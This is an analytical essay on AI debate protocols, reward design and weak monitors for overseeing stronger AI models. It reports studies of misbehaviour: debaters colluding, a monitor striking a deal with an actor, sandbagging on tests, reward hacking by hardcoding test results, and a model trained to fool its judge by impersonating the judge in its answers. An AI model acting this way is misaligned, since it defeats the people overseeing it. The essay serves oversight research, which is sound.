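The theorem applies to questions for which "yes" and "no" each have an argument that a person could check step by step. For all but a small fraction *ε* of questions, Alice must be able to answer every sub-claim in some such argument, and for all but a fraction *ε* the argument must be stable. If we multiply all payoffs by *ρ*^(*d*+1), an honest Alice earns at least 1 − 2*ε* on average, whatever Bob does. If she answers a fraction *γ* of questions wrongly, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to about 1 − *γ*. She could earn at least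 1 − 2*ε* by being honest, so *γ* can't be much larger than 2*ε*, and with the approximations in the proof it is below 5*ε*. The guarantee is an average over questions, so it doesn't rule out a wrong answer to any particular one.

The same two bounds apply to any Nash equilibrium in which Alice doesn't randomise over strategies. Bob's best reply limits her payoff to about 1 − *γ*, and her best reply earns her at least 1 − 2*ε*, so she must nearly always be right. But such an equilibrium may not exist when both debaters have limited computing power, because Bob may need a new strategy each time Alice changes hers. A Stackelberg equilibrium avoids this problem by letting Bob choose last.

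The proof shows only that a small enough Bob exists. It builds his probabilities through a series of corrections, each of which requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could use the procedure to find him. The bound on his size also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each level. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims, and for 99 papers it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The authors therefore treat *q* as a small constant.

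### The block-sensitivity protocol

Li and colleagues cover the same class of stable arguments with simpler rules and a guarantee for each individual question.

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no".
2. She splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers each one. The agreed formula must turn these answers into her answer to the current claim, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit *ρ*, she loses.
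4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate repeats from step 2.
5. After *d* levels, the judge checks the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer to it is right, and otherwise Bob wins.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption, but the majority do not. Then at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are lies, and if Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance of picking a lie. Li and colleagues use round figures. If Alice claims that two thirds of the papers support the assumption and at most half do, she is lying about at least one sixth of all papers, so Bob's chance of picking a lie is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

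| Papers Alice counts as support, out of 99 | Lies she needs if the majority is against her | Chance that one random pick finds a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 65 | 16 | 25% | 4.1 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers. If she claims 50 of 99, she loses at once, even if she is telling the truth, because Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding a single lie.

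For other formulas, the sensitivity is the fractional block sensitivity. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ ≥ 0 so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and makes the total weight as small as possible. This smallest total is the sensitivity. He then picks sub-claim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ divided by the total.

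If Alice's answer to a claim is wrong, the sub-claims she has answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would correct her conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most *ρ*, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*. Alice is then defending another false claim one level down. Over *d* levels, the judge catches her with probability at least

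(1/*ρ*)^*d* = *ρ*^−*d*.

With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64. If the judge runs the debate 293 times and rejects Alice's answer as soon as she loses once, she gets away with a lie less than 1% of the time. An honest Alice never loses if she can find an argument with low sensitivity at every level. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, three levels produce 970,299 small claims, far more than the judge's 293 checks.

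Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on the sub-claims. He doesn't need to know which of them are false, or even whether Alice is wrong.

### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

Li and colleagues say that following the protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Strictly speaking, a dominant strategy must do at least as well as any other, whatever strategy the opponent uses.

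Honesty is a weakly dominant strategy for Alice, who wants to win, whenever she has an argument with low sensitivity. It wins with certainty against every Bob, so no strategy can do better. The dominance is only weak because, against a Bob who always picks the first sub-claim, she could also win with certainty if she lied about the others.

The prescribed random choice is not a dominant strategy for Bob. Suppose he happens to know that paper 12 does not support the assumption, although Alice has counted it as one that does. He wins for certain if he picks paper 12, whereas the random choice may win only 26% of the time. If Bob could always recognise a false sub-claim, picking one would be a dominant strategy. He can't recognise them in obfuscated arguments, and no fixed rule for choosing is best against every Alice, because the best choice depends on where she has put her lies. The random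 choice does guarantee him a minimum chance of winning wherever they are.

This guarantee is enough for full implementation if both debaters want to win. Since Alice can always win by being honest, Bob's chance of winning is zero in every Nash equilibrium. If Alice ever gave a wrong answer in equilibrium, Bob could get a positive chance of winning by choosing at random as prescribed, so he would have a reason to deviate. Every Nash equilibrium therefore gives the right answer, even if the debaters randomise. This result is stronger than the theorem for prover-estimator debate, which is about averages and requires Alice to lead.

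But the incentive behind it can be very weak. In a single run with three levels and *ρ* = 4, a lie may expose Alice to as little as a 1/64 chance of losing. If she cares even slightly about the verdict itself, as well as about winning, she may take that risk.

### Why the cost grows like *ρ*^*d*

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol in their model can do much better. To make the result as strong as possible, they treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees Alice's whole argument and can talk to her freely. The checker can learn whether a small claim is true only by making a human judgement or an equivalent query, and can make at most *m* of these.

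Start with a state in which Alice's conclusion is true and note how often the checker looks at each small claim. Suppose the sensitivity is at least *ρ* at each of the *d* levels. Then some set of small claims has two properties: reversing the truth of all of them would make the conclusion false, and the checker looks at any of them with probability at most *m*/*ρ*^*d*. Now consider a second state in which exactly these claims are reversed. If Alice says the same things in both states, the checker sees no difference until it looks at one of them. Its chance of accepting her answer therefore differs by at most *m*/*ρ*^*d* between the two states. To be right with probability 1 − *ε* in both, it needs

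*m* ≥ (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*^*d*.

With *ρ* = 4, three levels and 90% reliability, this means at least 52 checks.

The bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so it is consistent with two results in which the judge does little work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2026 that a judge can decide huge debates by reading a few bits, but they assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge makes one check, but Bob may have to redo the entire computation.

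When every step of an argument must be right, *ρ*^*d* is no smaller than the number of steps. Suppose Alice repeatedly halves a proof of about a million lines until she reaches single lines. Each split has a sensitivity of 2, because one false half is enough to invalidate the proof, so after 20 levels *ρ*^*d* is 2²⁰, the number of lines. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters in such cases supply mathematical sub-claims as proofs that a computer can check, and use the debate for empirical claims that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence.

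The protocol's treatment of human judgement as a black box is the assumption most open to question. Li and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful results about interactive proofs depend on access to the inner workings of a computation, but they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement. They leave open whether some weaker assumption would help, and whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

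### Whose motives still matter

In both doubly-efficient debate and the block-sensitivity protocol, an honest debater has a strategy that works against every opponent. So if the debater who is right wants to win, it doesn't matter what the other wants, even if that is to lose, flatter the judge or spread confusion. But doubly-efficient debate needs both debaters to have the right motive, for the same reason as the short debate about Alice's program does.

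The block-sensitivity protocol can relax this further because Bob only does a calculation and then makes a random draw. A judge with a trusted program for both doesn't need Bob. If the judge runs the debate enough times, almost every wrong answer fails, whatever Alice wants. Her motives matter only when she could defend the right answer, since she might lose on purpose. In doubly-efficient debate, no simple program could replace Bob, because he has to redo Alice's work and predict human judgements.

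A fine can deal with Alice's motives too. Suppose that the trusted program picks the sub-claims, the judge adopts Alice's answer unless she loses, and she is fined more than *ρ*^*d* if she loses, say 65 in the three-level example. Let the verdict be worth between 0 and 1 to her, as in Banerjee and colleagues' theorem. A wrong answer then gives her at most 1 − 65/64, which is negative, and honesty gives her at least 0, so she gives the right answer whichever verdict she prefers. The judge makes only one check per debate. But the fine is 65 times the most the verdict can be worth to her, which makes the judge's mistakes expensive. If the judge misjudges one small claim in 100, an honest Alice can expect to pay 0.65 per debate.

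Prover-estimator debate depends more heavily on both debaters' motives. The protocol's answer is always Alice's, and the rules only set her reward. Suppose she gives a wrong answer and Bob, who doesn't mind losing, says he is certain it is right. She collects the initial reward of 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), says at every level that his probability is about right, and gains or loses nothing more. An honest Alice earns the same amount against an honest Bob. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes using Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded, but the payoff would be just as high if the two were colluding.

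### Verification with a single prover

A second AI system may be unnecessary if a random draw can replace Bob. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two systems of equal ability, with proper incentives to debate, one of which tells the truth. They design protocols in which a single system, the prover, answers questions from a judge who can make a few human judgements. Earlier work had shown that this can't work for every computation, because if the result depends on each of many unpredictable judgements, the judge has to check them all.

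Chen and colleagues therefore cover two special cases. In the first, the result stays the same even if a fraction *ε* of the human judgements change, and the judge needs on the order of 1/*ε* checks if the prover's computing power is limited. In the second, a low-degree polynomial describes all the answers the judge could look up, and one query is enough. This case suits a database better than human opinion. Li and colleagues observe that the first condition is a special case of low sensitivity in which every judgement has the same weight. In the example with the papers, equal weights mean picking from all 99, which finds one of the 17 lies 17% of the time instead of 26%.

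Using a single prover helps implementation because the prover has nobody to collude with. A prover who wants to mislead the judge will usually fail, but the judge still can't obtain a correct verdict from a prover who prefers not to prove it.

### States that no affordable argument can separate

Measurability requires the judge to give the same verdict in two states if the debaters have the same evidence in both. When computing power is limited, the debaters may have effectively the same evidence in both states even though the facts differ and both debaters know it.

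Suppose that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption in one state and 49 in another, and that the debaters and the judge can make only one check in total. By the lower bound, if Alice makes the same case in both states, the judge's chance of accepting it can differ by at most 2%. If she wants acceptance in both, she will make the same case, so the protocol can barely distinguish the two states. With 50 checks, it can distinguish them. How finely a protocol can distinguish between states therefore depends on how many checks the participants can make as well as on the facts.

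A large enough fine can magnify a small difference such as this 2%, as in the example with a fine of 65. But the fine has to grow in proportion to *ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and 20 levels, either the number of checks or the size of the fine relative to the stakes would have to be around a trillion, and beyond some point neither is feasible.

Which states merge depends on the best argument that either debater can find, so a dishonest debater can't merge two states just by choosing a bad argument. Alice's division of the factor range into intervals is too sensitive to use, but the Miller-Rabin test still separates composite numbers from primes with little computation. What the debaters say may also separate two states if the debaters' preferences differ between those states, as in Maskin's example of the two fuel consumers.

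When two states with different correct answers merge, the judge must be wrong in one of them. The block-sensitivity protocol rejects the claim in both, so Alice loses when she truthfully reports a majority of 50 to 49. This is sensible if accepting a false claim would do more harm than rejecting a true one, but not if most of the important truths in a field rest on long chains of reasoning. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification short or robust enough to pass.

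## Rewards for agents whose preferences are unknown

The fine of 65 in the three-level debate deterred Alice because we assumed the verdict was worth at most 1 to her. A developer who has just trained a model may not know any such limit. Bergemann and colleagues study how to design rewards when the designer knows neither what an AI agent wants nor what it can do.

### Honest reports and obedient actions

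In their model, an agent's type covers its preferences, the actions it can take, its beliefs and the quality of the information it will receive. Events happen in this order.

1. The agent, which knows its own type, sends a report. This can be anything the designer can act on before deployment, such as a test score or an answer in an interview.
2. The designer recommends a plan of action and sets a reward schedule.
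3. The agent learns something about the state and acts.
4. It gets its own payoff from the action plus the reward. A reward of minus infinity stands for a prohibited action.

Ability is a kind of hard evidence, because an agent can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one that is too hard for it.

Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. If a designer can achieve an outcome in an equilibrium of some set of rules, she can also achieve it with rules under which agents report their types honestly and follow her recommendations. She asks for the agent's type, works out which messages that type would have sent under the original rules, and recommends the action it would then have taken. An agent that lied about its type would in effect be playing another type's strategy in the original game, which it had no reason to do. The rules must also deter an agent from both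 lying and disobeying, as when it feigns weakness during testing and then disobeys once deployed.

The principle greatly simplifies the search for good rules, but only for partial implementation, because the new rules may have bad equilibria that the original rules lacked. This matters a great deal with several agents but hardly at all with one, since a single agent can have a second equilibrium only if it is indifferent between two choices. Bergemann and colleagues mainly study partial implementation and leave collusion to later work.

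### Which agents a reward can separate

Suppose Alice may be aligned or misaligned, and the designer wants to give her access to the company's servers only if she is aligned. Access is worth 1 to an aligned Alice and 5 to a misaligned one. The designer offers a bonus for declining access. An aligned Alice accepts access only if the bonus is at most 1, and a misaligned Alice declines only if it is at least 5, so no bonus meets both conditions. If access were worth 5 to an aligned Alice and 1 to a misaligned one, any bonus between 1 and 5 would work.

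The general test is whether the two types would gain in total by swapping what the designer assigns them. Let *U*_t(*a*) be type *t*'s payoff from *a*, before any reward. Rewards can support a policy that assigns *a* to type *t* and *a*′ to type *t*′ exactly when

*U*_t(*a*) + *U*_t′(*a*′) ≥ *U*_t(*a*′) + *U*_t′(*a*).

When the misaligned Alice values access at 5, the left side is 1 and the right side is 5. With more types, the total must not rise when types pass their assignments around any cycle, a condition Rochet published in 1987. To cover agents that learn something after reporting, Bergemann and colleagues add a similar condition on swaps between the actions an agent takes after different signals. They also count a cycle only if each type in it can imitate the next. If only an aligned Alice could pass a certain test, the failed swap would no longer matter, and the designer could give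 access to whoever passed.

Tests of ability are less helpful because a strong agent can imitate a weak one. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' applications, the right action lies between 0 and 1, an agent with bias *b* wants to go *b* higher, and the designer sets a cap. The best cap for a known bias is 1 − *b*, or the highest action the agent can take if that is lower. Suppose a weak agent has a bias of 0.1 and cannot go above 0.7, while a strong agent has a bias of 0.4. The designer would like to cap the strong agent at 0.6, but it would fail the test on purpose to get the weak agent's cap of 0.7. So caps cannot fall as tested ability rises. Testing therefore gains the designer nothing over a single cap if stronger agents are more biased, but if they are less biased, she does as well as if she knew each agent's type.

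### Scoring debaters on each other's reports

With a second agent, the designer can compare one agent's report with the other's. We can recast one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples as a code review. Half of all programs are correct, and neither Alice nor Bob finds a fault in those. In a faulty program, exactly one of them finds the fault. Each is equally likely to be the one who finds it, and the finder cannot demonstrate it. Each gains 1 if the judge accepts the program, whether or not it works. The judge wants to accept only if both found nothing.

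If Alice finds nothing, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Bob found nothing either. If she finds a fault, she is certain that he found nothing. The designer knows these beliefs and scores each report by how well the corresponding belief predicts the other debater's report. The score is twice the probability assigned to what the other debater reports, minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible reports.

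| Alice's report | Bob reports "clean" | Bob reports "fault" |
|---|---|---|
| "clean" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "fault" | 1 | −1 |

Suppose Bob is honest. If Alice has found no fault, she expects a reward of 5/9 from saying so and 1/3 from inventing one. If she has found a fault, she gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Lying lowers her expected reward by 2/9 in either case. The designer also deducts 1 from each debater's reward whenever the judge accepts, which cancels their interest in the verdict.

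Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can implement any policy the agents can carry out, provided that different types have different beliefs about the other agents. The designer multiplies the score by a number Λ of at least *M*/*δ*, where *M* is the most an agent can gain from a false report, leaving out the score, and *δ* is the smallest squared distance between any two types' beliefs. In the code review *δ* is 2/9, so if a debater could gain at most 1 from a false report, Λ would have to be at least 4.5. If one type thought there was a 50% chance that Bob had found nothing and another thought 51%, Λ would have to be at least 5,000 with the same possible gain. The designer must also know each type's beliefs and preferences in detail.

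Besides the honest equilibrium, there is one in which Alice always says "fault" and Bob always says "clean". Alice gets 1 and would get 7/9 by switching to "clean", while Bob gets 1/9 and would get −1 by switching to "fault". Neither switches, so the judge rejects every program, which is wrong half the time. Two debaters that could rely on each other would prefer a pact to always say "clean", which would give each of them 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 from honesty. The judge would then accept every program. The pact isn't an equilibrium, because either debater could gain by breaking it. If both debaters know whether the program works, the score only rewards agreement, and it has the same bad equilibria as the rule that fined Alice and Bob for disagreeing.

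Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a related method on language models. Their designer doesn't need to know the models' beliefs. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely Bob's answer is, first without seeing Alice's answer and then after seeing it. Alice's score is

log Pr(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log Pr(Bob's answer).

If her answer raises the expert's estimate from 25% to 50%, she scores log 2, or about 0.69. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone starts from the same beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher score. This is an advantage over the code review, where Alice gets more from the lopsided equilibrium than from honesty. But an equilibrium in which all the models swap the labels of their answers would give equally good predictions and the same scores.

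In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. This worked better than rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly. When the task was only to tell honest models from deceptive ones, direct judges did worse than chance against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceiver was more than 100 times larger. This is encouraging for a weak judge who faces one deceiver, but the theorems cover only agents that deceive on their own, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely open.

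### Coupling two debaters' rewards

Some of Bergemann and colleagues' rewards rule out bad equilibria, but they require strong assumptions about what the agents want. Suppose Alice and Bob each estimate what a program will cost to repair, and both know the true cost. Alice would like to name a figure 30 too high and Bob a figure 30 too low, and each loses the square of the distance from their preferred figure. Without rewards, each names the figure they prefer.

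If each debater must also pay 4.5 times the square of the difference between the two estimates, then in the only Nash equilibrium Alice's estimate is 3 too high and Bob's is 3 too low. Raising the multiplier to 49.5 cuts both errors to 0.3. The judge never needs to know the true cost or which debater wants the higher figure.

A penalty for disagreement is enough here only because the biases are equal and opposite. If Alice wanted to be 60 too high and Bob 30 too low, a heavy penalty would push both towards a figure 15 too high. Bergemann and colleagues' general rewards correct for this, provided the two biases lie on a known curve along which one falls as the other rises. Both biases can then be inferred from the remaining difference between the estimates, and the rewards use that difference to offset each bias. The equilibrium is unique for every pair of biases on the curve.

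The curve excludes the most worrying case for debate, in which Alice and Bob have the same network weights and both want a figure that is 30 too high. They then name the same wrong figure and incur no penalty.

### A weak monitor whose own bias is unknown

In Bergemann and colleagues' last application, a weak monitor sets the terms for a stronger agent, the actor. The right action *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The actor learns *θ* and wants to choose *θ* + *b*. The monitor never learns *θ* but can detect the bias *b*, perhaps by reading the actor's reasoning. The monitor may have a bias *w* of its own and want *θ* + *w*.

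If the monitor may choose any reward schedule, it can cancel as much of the actor's bias as it likes, and the action will be *θ* + *w*, with the monitor's bias *w* in place of the actor's. The human can sometimes do better by giving the monitor less authority. Suppose *w* is 0.1 and the actor has a bias of 0.3 with probability *p* and no bias otherwise. If *p* is below about 9%, the human does best to limit the monitor to approving the actor or replacing it with a fixed action. Between 9% and 12%, the monitor should choose which actions to permit, and above 12% it should choose the rewards.

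A restricted list of reward schedules does better than all of these. Each schedule cancels one particular bias for actions between 0 and 1. It also offers two extreme actions, say 1.8 and −0.8, with rewards that tempt the actor only if the monitor has misjudged or misreported the bias. Suppose *b* is 0.3 and *w* is 0.1. The monitor would like to cancel only 0.2, so that the actor chooses *θ* + 0.1. But if it did, the actor would jump to 1.8 whenever *θ* is above 0.9. That would raise the monitor's expected loss from 0.01 to about 0.056, so the monitor cancels the full 0.3 and the actor chooses *θ*.

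The human only needs to know a limit on the monitor's bias to place the bait, but without a limit no placement works. A larger limit requires placing the bait further out. The upper bait must lie beyond 1.56 for a limit of 0.1, and beyond about 22 for a limit of 10.

The monitor's only best choice is the honest one, assuming that the actor will take the bait and choose 1.8. But the monitor could offer to cancel only 0.2 if the actor promised never to choose 1.8. With the numbers above, both would gain, because the monitor would get almost exactly the actions it wants and the actor would keep some of its bias and earn more reward. Nash equilibrium and backward reasoning do not account for promises that two agents can keep.

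### How large the reward must be

We can now work out what a designer needs to know about a debater's private interests. Let Alice earn *R* if she wins the debate. A false verdict is worth an extra *v* to her, and the judge catches a lie with probability *q*, in which case she gets nothing. Honesty earns her *R* for certain. Lying earns her *R* + *v* with probability 1 − *q*. Lying therefore pays when

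(1 − *q*)(*R* + *v*) > *R*, or equivalently *v* > *qR*/(1 − *q*).

Li and colleagues calculate that one round of sampling papers has a 1/4 chance of exposing a lie. With *R* = 1, lying becomes much less attractive if the judge repeats the check independently and rejects Alice's answer if any check fails.

| Independent checks | Chance that a lie survives | Lying pays if *v* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
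| 1 | 3 in 4 | 1/3 |
| 10 | about 1 in 18 | about 16.8 |
| 25 | about 1 in 1,300 | about 1,300 |
| 50 | about 1 in 1.8 million | about 1.8 million |

A fine for getting caught has the same effect as a larger *R*, since only the sum of the two matters. Doubling the reward doubles the largest *v* it can cover, and two or three extra checks have the same effect. Extra checks are therefore usually cheaper, but they must be independent. If one lie in 100 contains a mistake that the judge misses every time, *q* can never exceed 0.99, and a debater gains by lying whenever *v* is above 99, however many checks the judge makes.

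If the designer knows that *v* is at most *V*, a reward above *V*(1 − *q*)/*q* is enough. Without such a bound, no reward is enough, because for every *R* and every *q* below 1, a large enough *v* makes lying worthwhile. A probability distribution over *v* lets her make dishonest types rare, but does not rule them out. The rewards also concern only the verdict, not what else a transcript conveys. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves a limit on how far a debate can hide one debater's private solution from its opponent and the judge.

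Very large stakes are not far-fetched if accepting a program with a back door could help Alice to seize resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. The essay proposes training AIs to value extra resources less and less, for example with the utility function

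*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*),

where *w* is wealth in dollars. No amount of wealth is worth more than 1 to such an AI. If it thinks developers will honour their offer with a probability of 51%, about $394 is enough to make it cooperate.

The same function limits what Alice can gain from a false verdict. If she lies and the judge catches her one time in four, her expected utility is at most 3/4. If she is sure she will be paid for honesty, any payment above $139 gives her more utility than lying, whatever she would gain from a false verdict. If she trusts the judge to pay only 80% of the time, the payment must be more than about $277. If her trust is below 75%, this argument doesn't guarantee that any payment will work.

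So the designer doesn't need to limit the stakes if there is a limit on how much Alice can care about them. Forethought gives reasons to think that training could produce such preferences, mainly that risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately. I don't think a protocol should rely on risk aversion until someone has shown that it survives in capable models.

### Is a training reward something the agent values?

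These calculations treat *R* as something Alice wants, but a developer directly controls only a number that a training algorithm uses to adjust the model. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and should not be understood as a utility function. An agent rewarded for picking up rubbish becomes more inclined to pick up rubbish, but it need not want the reward. A follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, applies the distinction to models that cheat on tasks. A model that writes the expected test results into its code has found an unintended way to earn reward, but it could do this without caring about reward.

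If Alice merely repeats what training has strengthened, *v* has no effect, because the training algorithm never adds it to her reward. Honest answers always earn *R* and lies earn it three times in four, so training favours honesty even if *R* is small. If Alice wants a false verdict and doesn't care about reward, no *R*, however large, deters her from lying when she answers, and training strengthens three of every four lies she tells. The formula applies in full only if Alice weighs the reward against the verdict.

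Bergemann and colleagues allow for models that understand how their behaviour will affect their later treatment, and for models that behave the same way without that understanding because of repeated selection. But when training selects debaters, it removes only the misconduct that a judge catches. If some false claims reliably fool the judge, the surviving lies will tend to use them, and *q* will fall.

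Some evidence suggests that models can come to act on what they believe a grader rewards, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that this tendency grew during reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues also cite studies in which language models' choices were fairly consistent, and more so in larger models. But they acknowledge that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, so an estimate of *v* made under one set of instructions may be wrong under another.

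Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers consider giving a model whatever it wants that they can easily provide, such as a high score, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. Developers would add a small bonus for good work. They could not so easily satisfy an AI that wants lasting influence over the models a company deploys.

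In a debate under this policy, Alice would lose her whole guaranteed score if the judge caught her lying, so she would have much more at stake than the bonus. Bob would lose nothing by overlooking her fault unless somebody else found it and blamed him. Otherwise, only the bonus would give him a reason to look, and if it were too small he would let faulty programs pass, like the indifferent Bob.

The policy also requires developers to find out what a model wants. Redwood Research proposes offering it a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of its favourite affordable outcome, then adjusting the reward until the model is indifferent. The post reports two attempts with Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for completing the task. In the other, it declined both options. It generally denied having preferences of this kind.

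## Trained language models as debaters

Implementation theory assumes that players know the answer, respond optimally to each other, act separately and care about their payoffs, and that they cannot fool the judge's checks. Trained language models only partly meet these assumptions. Experiments show where the models fall short, and economists have worked out what replaces Maskin's condition when some of the assumptions fail.

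### Do the debaters know the answer?

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two models argued about a story that the judge could not read. The debates raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of model judges from 48% to 76%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tried tasks without this difference in information, such as mathematics and coding problems. On those tasks, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly.

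*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* helps explain these mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as critic, agrees or disagrees. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem, judges whether the solution is correct. The last column of the table gives the improvement in the judge's score over a protocol in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

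| Debaters | Judge | Debaters solve alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | none |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | not significant |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

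The debaters solved more problems than the judge in every pair, but debate helped only when the critic was also better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judges treated an objection as evidence in itself and did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, so any objection they left unchecked was cheap talk, whether or not it was right.

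### When Alice and Bob know different things

If neither debater knows everything the other knows, Bayesian monotonicity takes the place of Maskin's condition. Postlewaite and Schmeidler, Palfrey and Srivastava, and Jackson developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s. Let *t*_i stand for what debater *i* knows. A deception *α* is a plan under which each debater *i* acts as if it knew *α*_i(*t*_i) instead. Whenever a deception leads to a wrong verdict, some debater *i* with some information *t*_i must have an alternative *y*, which depends on the others' reports, such that

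E[*u*_i(*y*(*α*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ)), *t*) | *t*_i] > E[*u*_i(*f*(*α*(*t*)), *t*) | *t*_i], and

E[*u*_i(*f*(*t*), *t*) | *t*′_i] ≥ E[*u*_i(*y*(*t*₋ᵢ), *t*) | *t*′_i] for every *t*′_i.

Debater *i* is again a whistle-blower. It wants *y* if the others are deceiving the judge, but would not want *y* if they were honest, whatever it knew. Honest reporting must also be an equilibrium. In *Bayesian Implementation* (1991), Jackson showed that with money and at least three players, these two conditions and a technical third one are necessary and sufficient for full implementation, as long as players don't randomise.

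In the code review where only one debater finds each fault, the scoring rule had a bad equilibrium in which Alice always said "fault" and Bob always said "clean". The judge can break it by offering Bob a bet that lets him act as a whistle-blower. Alice pays him 1 if she reports a fault, and he pays her 0.6 if she does not. If Alice is honest, Bob refuses the bet. When he has found nothing, she has a 1/3 chance of reporting a fault, so he would lose about 0.07 on average. When he has found the fault himself, he would lose 0.6 for certain. But if Alice always says "fault", Bob takes the bet and wins every time, so she does better to say "clean".

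This removes one bad equilibrium but allows another. If Alice says "fault" with probability 3/8 regardless of what she has found, and Bob always says "clean" and takes the bet with probability 5/36, neither can gain by changing strategy.

A debate can meet the condition only if each debater can infer something from its own information about what the other will report. If two copies of a model find exactly the same faults, each knows what the other has found, so bets of this kind are useless and Maskin's condition applies again. The designer also needs to know how often each debater finds a fault, and that rate changes during training.

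### Does honesty earn more?

Training can favour honesty only if honesty is rewarded more than lying, but most experiments measure the judge's accuracy instead. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) illustrate the difference with a rule they call OpenTrust, under which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. The judge would therefore be very accurate under OpenTrust, even though the rule rewards a lying model as much as an honest one.

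They propose comparing what an agent earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one:

score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, so a debater does better by arguing for the true answer. This is close to what an equilibrium condition requires, because the difference measures what a debater would gain by switching sides.

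In a small trial with 100 problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate gave the truth a larger advantage than any other protocol Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested. Letting the judge question a single adviser did worse than rewarding the adviser for agreeing with whatever the judge already believed. But the experimenters told the models which side to argue, so the trial shows how honesty and lying would be rewarded, but not whether training would lead models to choose the one with the higher reward.

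### Training Alice and Bob against each other

In *Training language models to win debates with self-play improves judge accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to debate about long texts, using debates the models themselves had produced. This training made the model judging the debates more accurate. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test at Google DeepMind, with debaters also called Alice and Bob. Alice solves a hard mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, then votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the remaining share. One network plays both roles and learns from both. The experimenters know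 the correct answers but use them only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. She inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic into about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and into almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

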